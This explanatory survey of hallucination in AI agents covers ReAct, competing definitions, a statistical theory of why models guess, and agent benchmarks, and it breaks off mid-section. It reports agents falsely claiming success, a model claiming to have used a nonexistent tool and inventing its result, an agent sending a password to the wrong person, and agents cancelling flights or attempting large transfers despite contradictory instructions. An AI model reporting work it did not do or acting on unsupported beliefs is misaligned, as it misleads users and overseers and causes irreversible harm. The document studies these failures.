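# Hallucination and unreliable reasoning in foundation-model agents: the case against ad hoc design and the evidence for structured designs

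## What is a foundation-model agent, and what does it mean for one to hallucinate?

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Most in this field are language models, which take in text and produce text. An agent is a system that runs such a model in a loop to pursue a goal. The model chooses an action, the surrounding code carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. People use agents to write software, operate web pages and handle customers' requests.

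Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce output that is fluent and plausible but false or unsupported by their input. When a chatbot hallucinates, someone reads a wrong answer, but an agent's hallucinated output may be a command that does irreversible damage. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent architectures, gives the example of deleting the wrong file.

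### One turn of an agent loop

The code around the model is its scaffold, or harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. This text is the context, which is all the model can see when it produces its next output. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a request that the scaffold run a program (here, a command that prints the README). The scaffold runs the program, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. It ends when the model, instead of calling a tool, writes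 an ordinary message to the user, such as a statement that the diagram has been added.

In this arrangement, the model's working memory is mostly the transcript. Each request to the model is independent, so the model can use earlier steps only if the scaffold includes them again. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Codex compacts a long conversation by replacing it with a shorter list of items. The loop stops when a message arrives, and nothing in the basic loop compares that message with the file on disk.

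Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the cycle as a set of equations. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a belief state $b_t$, its internal picture of its surroundings. It forms a plan and turns the plan into an action:

$$p_t = \Phi(b_t, g), \qquad a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$$

The environment then moves from its true state $s_t$ to a new state $s_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The agent receives an observation and updates its memory:

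$$o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Last, the agent computes a new belief state $b_{t+1}$ from the old one, the memory, the action, the observation and any feedback. The true state $s_t$ does not appear in the formulas for the plan and the action. The agent plans from $b_t$ alone, so a false belief directly affects its actions. Since $b_{t+1}$ depends partly on $b_t$, the false belief can also persist into later steps.

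### ReAct as the plain example

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that many later agents follow. It adds the set of all language, $L$, to the set of actions an agent can perform, $A$. An action from $L$, called a "thought", changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation, but it stays in the context and so influences what the model generates next. The method needed no extra training. The researchers put one to six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google language model, and let it continue in the same style.

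One of their runs comes from ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. The task is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The model first writes a thought that splits the task into finding a knife, cleaning it at the sink and putting it down. It then writes a second thought listing likely places to find a knife. It goes to each cabinet and drawer in turn, and the game's output shows either what is there or that it is closed. The model sees a knife on countertop 2, writes that it has found one and must now take it, and takes it. It then writes that the sink comes next, goes there, cleans the knife and puts it on countertop 1.

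Given prompts that contained no thoughts, the same model also found the knife in the same game. But it tried to clean the knife while standing at a countertop, got the reply "Nothing happens", and then kept repeating actions without making progress. Over 134 games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time and the best action-only prompt 45%.

It is less clear whether the written reasoning accounts for ReAct's performance. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance in ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples resemble the task, and reports that even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt it. ReAct also seems to trade hallucinations for reasoning errors. Yao and colleagues compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning but cannot look anything up, on HotpotQA, a set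 of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. In hand-labelled samples of each method's failures, hallucination accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck in repetition, accounted for 16% of the chain-of-thought failures and 47% of ReAct's. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with ReAct, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%.

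### Contradicting the context and contradicting the world

The word "hallucination" had a narrower meaning when it entered the field. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers similarly called a summary hallucinated if it contained anything the document did not support, even if it was true. When people began asking models questions without attaching a document, the word came to cover factual errors also.

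So there are two kinds of falsehood under one name. A summary that says a company beat analysts' expectations, when the article says it missed them, contradicts the context. An answer that gives the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature to Haruki Murakami contradicts the world, since Jon Fosse won it. Lin and colleagues call these failures of faithfulness and of factuality. (Many papers use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead, but "extrinsic" can mean unverifiable from the source, false in the world or inconsistent with the training data, depending on the paper.)

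The two standards can disagree about the same sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when someone asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That is unfaithful to the passage and true of the world. Their solution is to make anyone who uses the word state three things: a reference world $W$ that fixes what is true, a view $V$ of the part the model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. An output $y$ to an input $x$ then hallucinates if at least one claim $c$ that it expresses comes out false:

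$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x, c) = \text{false}$$

Here $C(y)$ is the set of claims in the output, and $T_{W,P}$ labels each one true, false or unknown. An unknown claim does not count as a hallucination. This definition keeps two people from using different reference worlds without noticing, but it doesn't settle which one is right for a given task.

### Why agents need a wider definition

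An agent's output is often a command, which isn't true or false. In another example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the form's only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a click on a submit button anyway. To call that click a hallucination, one has to judge what it assumes, which is that the button exists.

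Lin and colleagues give three further reasons for a wider term: an agent has more parts that can go wrong than a bare model does, an error can pass through several steps before anyone sees it, and the consequences can be physical. An agent's report on its own work can also be false. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) tested agents on replicas of office software and scored them by comparing the stored data before and after each task. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to organize files into a "hub" on the storage service Box. Without documentation, it tried an unrelated feature, got empty responses, and reported success. With the right documentation in its context, the same model completed the task.

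### Hallucinated actions and wrong ones

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agent hallucination, defines a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the agent's instructions, the history of its run or its current observations. Under this definition, hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions, because an action can also be wrong when the model lacks domain knowledge or plans badly from accurate information.

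The failed knife run contains both a planning error and a hallucination. The agent planned badly when it tried to clean the knife before walking to the sink. The knife and the sink were both real, but the steps were in the wrong order. A few moves later, the agent tried to take the same knife from countertop 2, although it had already picked that knife up and the game had just listed the contents of countertop 2 with no knife among them. This second command is a hallucination by Zhang and colleagues' definition because the history and the observation both contradict it.

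The distinction matters for design because a simple check can reject a click on a button that isn't on the page using only what is already in the context, while catching a bad plan built on true premises requires knowledge of the task. However, the boundary depends on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues class errors caused by lost history as wrong but not hallucinated. By that rule, an agent that repeats a step is hallucinating if the record of the step is still in its context, but is merely wrong if it repeats the step because compaction removed the record.

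Other researchers define hallucination differently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues limit the word to false beliefs about the environment. They treat ignoring the user's goal as a separate fault, whereas Zhang and colleagues would count it as hallucination. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) counts any action that does not reduce the expected time left to complete the task. Under that definition, shutting down a component unrelated to a security incident is a hallucination, even if the agent has described the component correctly. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, includes settling on a criminal charge before reading all the facts, and *HalluClear* (2026), on agents that operate screens, includes broken chains of logic. Pysklo and colleagues classify reasoning failures separately from hallucination.

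*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the reference answer. That definition would pass one of the ReAct runs that Yao and colleagues classified as a hallucinated success. The agent was asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. Its searches returned a district of Venice and then nothing. It then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came first, which was scored as correct. Because definitions differ this much, the hallucination rate on one agent benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

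### Where in the loop it happens

Lin and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they arise. The examples below are theirs.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent misreads the goal, splits it up badly or forms an unsupported plan | A user wants a restaurant suitable for elderly relatives, and the agent suggests one that specializes in very spicy crayfish |
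| Execution | The agent picks a tool that doesn't exist or fills in its inputs wrongly | The agent calls "get kyoto travel info", a tool nobody has built |
| Perception | The agent's observation departs from what is there | A chair stands to the right of a bookshelf, and the agent reports it on the left |
| Memory | The agent retrieves or updates stored information wrongly | A user cancels tomorrow morning's meetings, and the agent clears the whole day |
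| Communication | Agents pass inaccurate messages to each other | "Code review" turns into "cold review", then "gold review", then "old review" |

This is a useful guide to where to look for hallucinations, but a loose definition of them. Clearing a whole day's calendar could be an ordinary mistake, and the survey's wording, "fictitious or erroneous operations", covers nearly any mistake. The survey also describes agent hallucinations as arising within the agent's cognitive processes, yet it lists a distorted camera lens among the causes of perception hallucinations. Such categories are also hard to tell apart in practice. Liu, Yang and colleagues asked trained annotators to sort failures into a different set of five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use). The annotators initially agreed on the category 81.9% of the time, compared with 98.9% for whether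 a run had failed at all.

### Ad hoc design, structured design and workflows

In an ad hoc design, builders assemble the scaffold by trial and error, without explicit components, interfaces or checks for known kinds of failure. In a structured design, they specify the components, the permitted transitions between them and the checks in advance. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) proposes one form of structure, borrowed from classical planning software, in which the agent writes down the objects in the problem, the actions, what each action requires and changes, and the constraints before it starts planning. According to the paper, ordinary agents model the problem and reason about it in a single pass of text generation, so the structure stays implicit and can shift. In the household game, an explicit rule that cleaning requires standing at the sink would have exposed the misordered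 step before the agent tried it.

*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. In a typical workflow, one model call writes an outline, code checks the outline against set criteria, and another model call writes the document. Every workflow has some structure, but an agent can also be structured if the model chooses its own steps inside a scaffold that limits and checks them. A simple design is not necessarily ad hoc. Anthropic reports that the most successful teams it worked with used simple, composable patterns rather than complex frameworks.

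Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Design Patterns* that hallucination and poor reasoning in foundation models combine with frequently ad hoc system design to produce unreliable and brittle applications. They propose a framework of five subsystems as the remedy. If they are right, replacing an ad hoc scaffold with a structured one, without changing the model, should make failures rarer or easier to contain. Their own demonstration is a qualitative case study of ReAct, so measurements of that effect have to come from other work.

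## Why do foundation models state falsehoods with confidence?

The hallucinations that Dao and colleagues hope to contain begin in the model, before anyone builds a scaffold around it. In May 2025 a team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of team member Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to two causes. Fitting a model to text makes some false output hard to avoid, and the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, restates the argument and tests the team's proposed remedy on newer models.

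### A generator is also a classifier

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model is a probability distribution $\hat{p}$ over texts, fitted to the distribution $p$ that the training data came from. Kalai and colleagues assume the ideal case, in which every training text is true. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set $\mathcal{V}$ and an error set $\mathcal{E}$. The generative error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$.

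Now imagine an exam that asks only for sorting. Half the items are valid texts drawn from $p$, the other half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can sit this exam, because it assigns every text a probability. The rule is to call a text valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and an error otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items that this rule mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then for any base model

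$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The first correction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second is $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the real distribution assign to those texts, so a small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration.

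The proof covers two kinds of mistake on the exam. In the first, the model gives a false text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rule accepts it. That text makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the exam, so it adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate. In the second, the model gives some valid texts a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rule rejects them. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts at or below the threshold as the real distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total, since each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and the rest must fall on errors.

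A person's birthday gives a simple example of the bound. There are 365 possible statements of the date, one valid and 364 false. If the training sample omits the valid one and the model has no other information, it gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule labels every statement an error. It is right on the false half of the exam and wrong on the valid half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, which is very close to the model's true error rate of 364/365.

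In a real model, $\delta$ should be small because pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training texts. If we multiply every probability above the threshold by a factor $s$ and renormalize, the slope of that loss at $s = 1$ has magnitude $\delta$. So whenever $\delta$ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment if the model is flexible enough to allow it. This argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture or on its producing one word at a time.

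### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most where no classifier could do well. A model can learn to reject "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a name to a date of birth. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already analyzed this case in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They used Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of the sample that occurs exactly once. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly caught has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a new species.

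Facts without a pattern behave the same way. Let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the share of $N$ training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} ,$$

where $K$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The corrections take little off this when $N$ is large. With a billion examples, the term for wrong answers is about half a percentage point and so is the sampling term, which leaves a floor near 19% for a calibrated model. (With only a million examples, the sampling term alone is 12 points.) They also give an algorithm that comes close to this floor, so for calibrated models it can't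 be raised much. According to Kalai and colleagues, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

The floor explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since it appears many times in the training data. It does not explain why they invent references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors and publishers advertise their work, so most references appear more than once and there is no statistical reason a model must get them wrong.

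Kalai and colleagues attribute those errors to models that fit the task badly. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" that determines the answer is too far back. On an even mix of the two sentences, it must therefore fail at least half the time. Modern models can also fit a task badly. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. Models receive text in chunks called tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. Errors in the training data and questions unlike anything in it also contribute to false answers.

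### Does "inevitable" follow?

The proofs show that a model can always avoid falsehoods by giving up calibration. Suppose the model is again asked for the unknown birthday, but "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer. Suppose too that real text gives the date in a share $\alpha$ of cases and "I don't know" in the rest. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. But it puts probability 1 on a reply that appears in real text only $1 - \alpha$ of the time, so $\delta = \alpha$, and the bound falls to zero or below.

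Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the claim to base models. A system that answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Adding honest abstentions to the training data does not exempt a base model, because the theorem already allows for them. The change has to come from later training, which can move the model away from the distribution of text. Published measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and reinforcement learning made it less so.

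*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to argue for a stronger conclusion, that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Its first proof is a diagonal argument of the kind Cantor used on infinite sets. Given a list of all possible models $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible inputs $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the correct answer to each $s_i$ is defined to be something other than what $h_i$ outputs, so every model is wrong on at least one input. Another proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. It follows that any model must err on infinitely many programs, because if it erred on only finitely many, one could store the right answers to those in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting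 problem.

These results only weakly explain why DeepSeek-V3 makes up a birthday. The diagonal argument defines the correct answer as one the model did not output, and the input could be a string nobody will ever type. A companion theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof has a slip. It chooses the model to contradict on input $k$ by the formula $k \bmod (k+1)$, which always equals $k$, so each model is contradicted only once. A schedule that keeps returning to every model would repair the proof. The halting proof allows the model to answer only 0 or 1, which rules out the reply "I don't know".

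Most of the disagreement is over that last point. Mohsin and colleagues correctly treat a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but an incomplete system need not state falsehoods. In *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, OpenAI accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues' argument from learning theory is close to Kalai and Vempala's. It holds that a model has to memorize facts with no pattern one by one, and that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of facts.

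### Why the fault survives later training

If later training is free to teach abstention, why do finished models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. A guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so it should guess. The same holds at 1% confidence. Now let an error cost 3 points. The guess earns

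$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

points on average, and abstaining, at 0, is far better.

In general, with confidence $q$ and a penalty $L$ for errors, answering beats abstaining when $q - (1-q)L > 0$, which rearranges to $q > L/(1+L)$. To make a model answer only above some threshold $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has $t = 0$. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than an answer containing hallucinations. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which asks models to repair faults in real software and gives zero to both a broken patch and an honest statement of uncertainty.

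A model's accuracy score doesn't show how often it states falsehoods, because it counts wrong answers and refusals to answer the same way. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and its GPT-5-mini on 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. Yet o4-mini had the higher accuracy, at 20.6% to 16.0%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should always guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

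There is also direct evidence that later training inflates confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open model families. In all four, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose when training moved from imitating example answers to learning from preferences between answers. The average rise was 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. A single rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the difference, so the training seems to have made the models' probabilities more extreme without destroying the information in them.

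Still, the claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist rests on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues show that a developer who picks models by accuracy will favour models that guess, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results.

### Stating the score in the question

Their remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to keep the existing benchmarks and write the scoring rule into each question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes as a student does. To see what behavior this would encourage, they tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on four leading models of early 2026, with and without the rubric stated. In this method, the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

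| Model | Accuracy, rubric unstated: alone / with check | Score, stated penalty of 1: alone / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check lowers plain accuracy in every case and raises the penalized score. Telling models the rule also matters. Grok 4 on its own scored 0.22 when told the penalty and 0.02 when the same penalty was applied without telling it. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero without the check, so it would have done better to answer nothing.

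Moon asked whether models that abstain under such a rule are following it, and found that smaller models mostly are not. Their abstention depended far more on the prompt's wording than on the threshold. The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

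To test whether the models simply didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each one its own earlier answer, a stated chance that the answer was correct, and the rule. The 12 models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means applying the threshold and 0 means ignoring it. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded to the threshold in this exercise, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

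Training on the rule helped only in part. One 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an unseen threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from 1% to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly across thresholds, but the same instruction also undid its abstention. These results don't refute Kalai and colleagues, whose frontier models did respond to the stakes and whose proposal concerns what developers optimize over years. But they do mean that a high abstention rate is poor evidence that a model's abstentions are based on its chance of being right. An agent builder who writes "only act if you are 90% sure" into a prompt should not assume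 that the number affects when the agent acts.

### Does the model have a signal that it doesn't know?

With some qualifications, the evidence suggests that models fail to abstain because they don't use their internal measure of ignorance, rather than because they lack one. A common technique is to show a model its answer in a fresh conversation, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "yes". Moon adjusted these probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong, and used ordinary code to apply the threshold for answering. With a 50% threshold, this rule answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models made the decision under the "I abstain" instruction, they answered 7%. So they had usable information about whether their answers were correct, but didn't use it when deciding whether to answer.

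Interpretability research, which studies the intermediate values a network computes, supports the same conclusion. Moon summarizes two results. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that these values, called hidden states, contain information about a model's errors that its stated confidence doesn't reveal. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that confidence predicts whether a model will abstain, and showed that it causes abstention in one model, so declining to answer is more than a habit of phrasing in that model. But they also found that large models departed from the thresholds they were given. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items when its instructions required only 10% confidence to answer, which is, if anything, overcautious.

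The self-assessments also transfer poorly to new questions. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, which included many obscure subjects, the outside rule at a 75% threshold scored worse than never answering. The decision trained into the 7-billion-parameter model tracked how hard questions are in general, since labels made from a different model's knowledge worked as well as labels made from its own. Moon calls this a "difficulty prior" as opposed to self-knowledge. A model can identify the kind of question that models get wrong and still be wrong about whether it has the answer to a particular one.

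### When training outweighs the text in front of the model

All of this concerns questions asked without a source. An agent usually has the relevant facts in its context, in a file or a tool's output, but it can still contradict them. Kalai and Vempala note that models asked to summarize or translate a document add facts that aren't in it, even when told to use only that document. They see no clear statistical reason why this must happen, since one could compare the output with the source and discard whatever doesn't match. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a larger reduction in hallucinations on tasks with a source than on tasks without one.

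One cause is that associations from training compete with what the prompt supplies. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes models that fill in ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne when prompted in Arabic with cues to an Arab setting. Moon's exercise with supplied probabilities happens to measure the same competition. Two model families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, gave the probability in the prompt only about half the weight (0.42 to 0.55) and their own estimate the rest, while OLMo 3 gave the prompt 0.89 to 0.98. The test is narrow because it supplied probabilities rather than documents, but such a wide gap between models of similar size suggests that how much weight a model gives its context depends a good deal on its training.

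### How far search and retrieval help

Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and placing them in the context before the model answers. It directly addresses the problem of facts seen only once in training, because a fact that appears once in a database is as easy to look up as one that appears a thousand times. Kalai and Vempala support consulting such a database even if it holds nothing beyond the training data, since a network stores rare facts less reliably than a table does. Retrieval also provides a source that a checker can compare the answer against. The ReAct experiments fit this account, since hallucination no longer appeared among the sampled failures once the model could search.

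Retrieval cannot supply a fact that no one recorded, or make the model report that its search found nothing. Kalai and colleagues observe that their scoring argument holds for any language model, with or without search. If the search fails and the grader gives no credit for "I don't know", guessing still gives the best expected score. The ReAct agent guessed in this way when it picked the board game San Marco after its search had found only a district of Venice. Search is also little help with miscounted letters, or when a model has the right page in its context but follows its training instead.

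Retrieving more text isn't a reliable fix either. Mohsin and colleagues argue that limited context forces a system to choose among documents, that ranking errors let irrelevant ones in, and that the share of useful information falls as the search widens. A retrieval system can therefore give the model a well-sourced page about the wrong San Marco.

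## How does a hallucination turn into a wrong action?

An agent that contradicts its own context then acts on the error. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace where agents use office software. The agent had to message several colleagues in separate private chats about invalid passwords. It had just written to Mike Chen, and Mark Johnson was next. To open Mark's chat, it needed to click button 57 on the page and then type his username. Instead it issued a single command, a click on button 57 with "mark_johnson" attached. The page did not change, and the next observation still showed the chat with Mike. The agent proceeded as if the switch had worked and sent Mike the message meant for Mark, including the password.

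The malformed click was a plain mistake, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to poor knowledge of how web pages work. The hallucination came one step later, when the agent treated Mark's chat as open although the observation showed Mike's. Its plan was reasonable given that error, since sending the message would have been correct in Mark's chat. The text box existed and the message was well formed, so nothing about the command would make the software reject it. Someone who inspected only the command would find nothing wrong with it, and noticing the mistake after the message was sent would not get the password back.

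### Freezing the agent at the point of decision

Failures like this are hard to study because a second run of the same task may never reach the same screen. For MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, including websites, office software and programming tasks. They looked for steps where the situation tended to mislead agents but the context held enough evidence for a correct choice, and saved the whole context at each one. They could then give any model the saved context and ask for one next action. To get more cases, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite a detail of the observation, such as the question a colleague asks. The same model judged each action as faithful, hallucinated or incomplete. "Incomplete" covers an agent that invents nothing but also fails to report that the task can't be done.

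In the benchmark, an action is hallucinated if it contradicts the instructions, the history or the current observation. The saved cases come from six kinds of risky situation. The table shows the lowest and highest hallucination rates among the 11 models with complete results, with flawed histories split into two rows.

| Situation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| The user's goal is impossible, such as filling in a field that isn't there | 41.2% | 65.0% |
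| Someone asks the agent a question it has no information to answer | 32.3% | 49.6% |
| The history contains repeated actions that the agent should abandon | 22.7% | 59.1% |
| The environment did not change as expected after an action | 20.5% | 56.4% |
| The instructions turn out to be ambiguous, incomplete or misleading | 20.3% | 49.3% |
| The history contains actions that the environment reported as errors | 18.5% | 40.4% |
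| A pop-up appears | 0% | 15.0% |

In one case, the agent asks a colleague for the participant list of a meeting, and the colleague asks which department organized the meeting. The agent has not been told. DeepSeek-chat answered that it was the Engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on chat conversations encourages such guesses, but did not test this.

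Overall hallucination rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, excluding DeepSeek-reasoner, which scored 25.7% but couldn't fit some of the saved contexts. The tests used moments chosen because agents tend to go wrong there, so these rates don't measure how often agents hallucinate at ordinary steps. The judge, o4-mini, agreed with human labels on 75.6% of a 160-case sample, so differences of two or three points between models mean little.

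### Measurements on newer models

The models in MIRAGE-Bench date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so its rates are out of date. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on recordings of an agent working in a Linux terminal. A model reads the terminal's output, often tens of thousands of characters, and answers a question about the state of the files or the cause of an error. GPT-4o was wrong on 38.4% of the 529 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 on 15.7% and GPT-5.5 on 5.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the newer models, because the reasoning models could use up to 16,000 tokens and the others 256. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.9% of questions about values directly visible in the output, but when the right answer was "cannot determine", it gave a definite answer 23.1% of the time.

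These tests measure what a model says about its surroundings, whereas *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The second task in each pair differs from the first by one change that makes it wrong to act, such as a contradiction in the instructions or a tool that fails. A model passes only if it acts in the first task and holds back in the second. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%.

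Many of the failures repeat the pattern of the chat case. In tasks where the reason not to act appeared only during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. So newer models misread their input much less often, but they are still poor at refraining from action when the evidence is conflicting or insufficient.

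### Calling a tool that isn't there

Agents also call tools that don't exist, or use an irrelevant tool because it is the only one available. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) calls both errors tool hallucination and tests for them with requests built around 296 tools. In the no-tool test, the user asks for a tool by name, but the prompt provides none. One request asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant using a tool called "get_restaurant_address". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, replied that it had used the tool and that the address was 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA. In the distractor test, the prompt provides an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

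Yin and colleagues then trained this model on tool-use problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes it more likely to repeat the ones that earn more reward. They ran this training twice, with the same data, reward and settings. The only difference was whether the model had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool.

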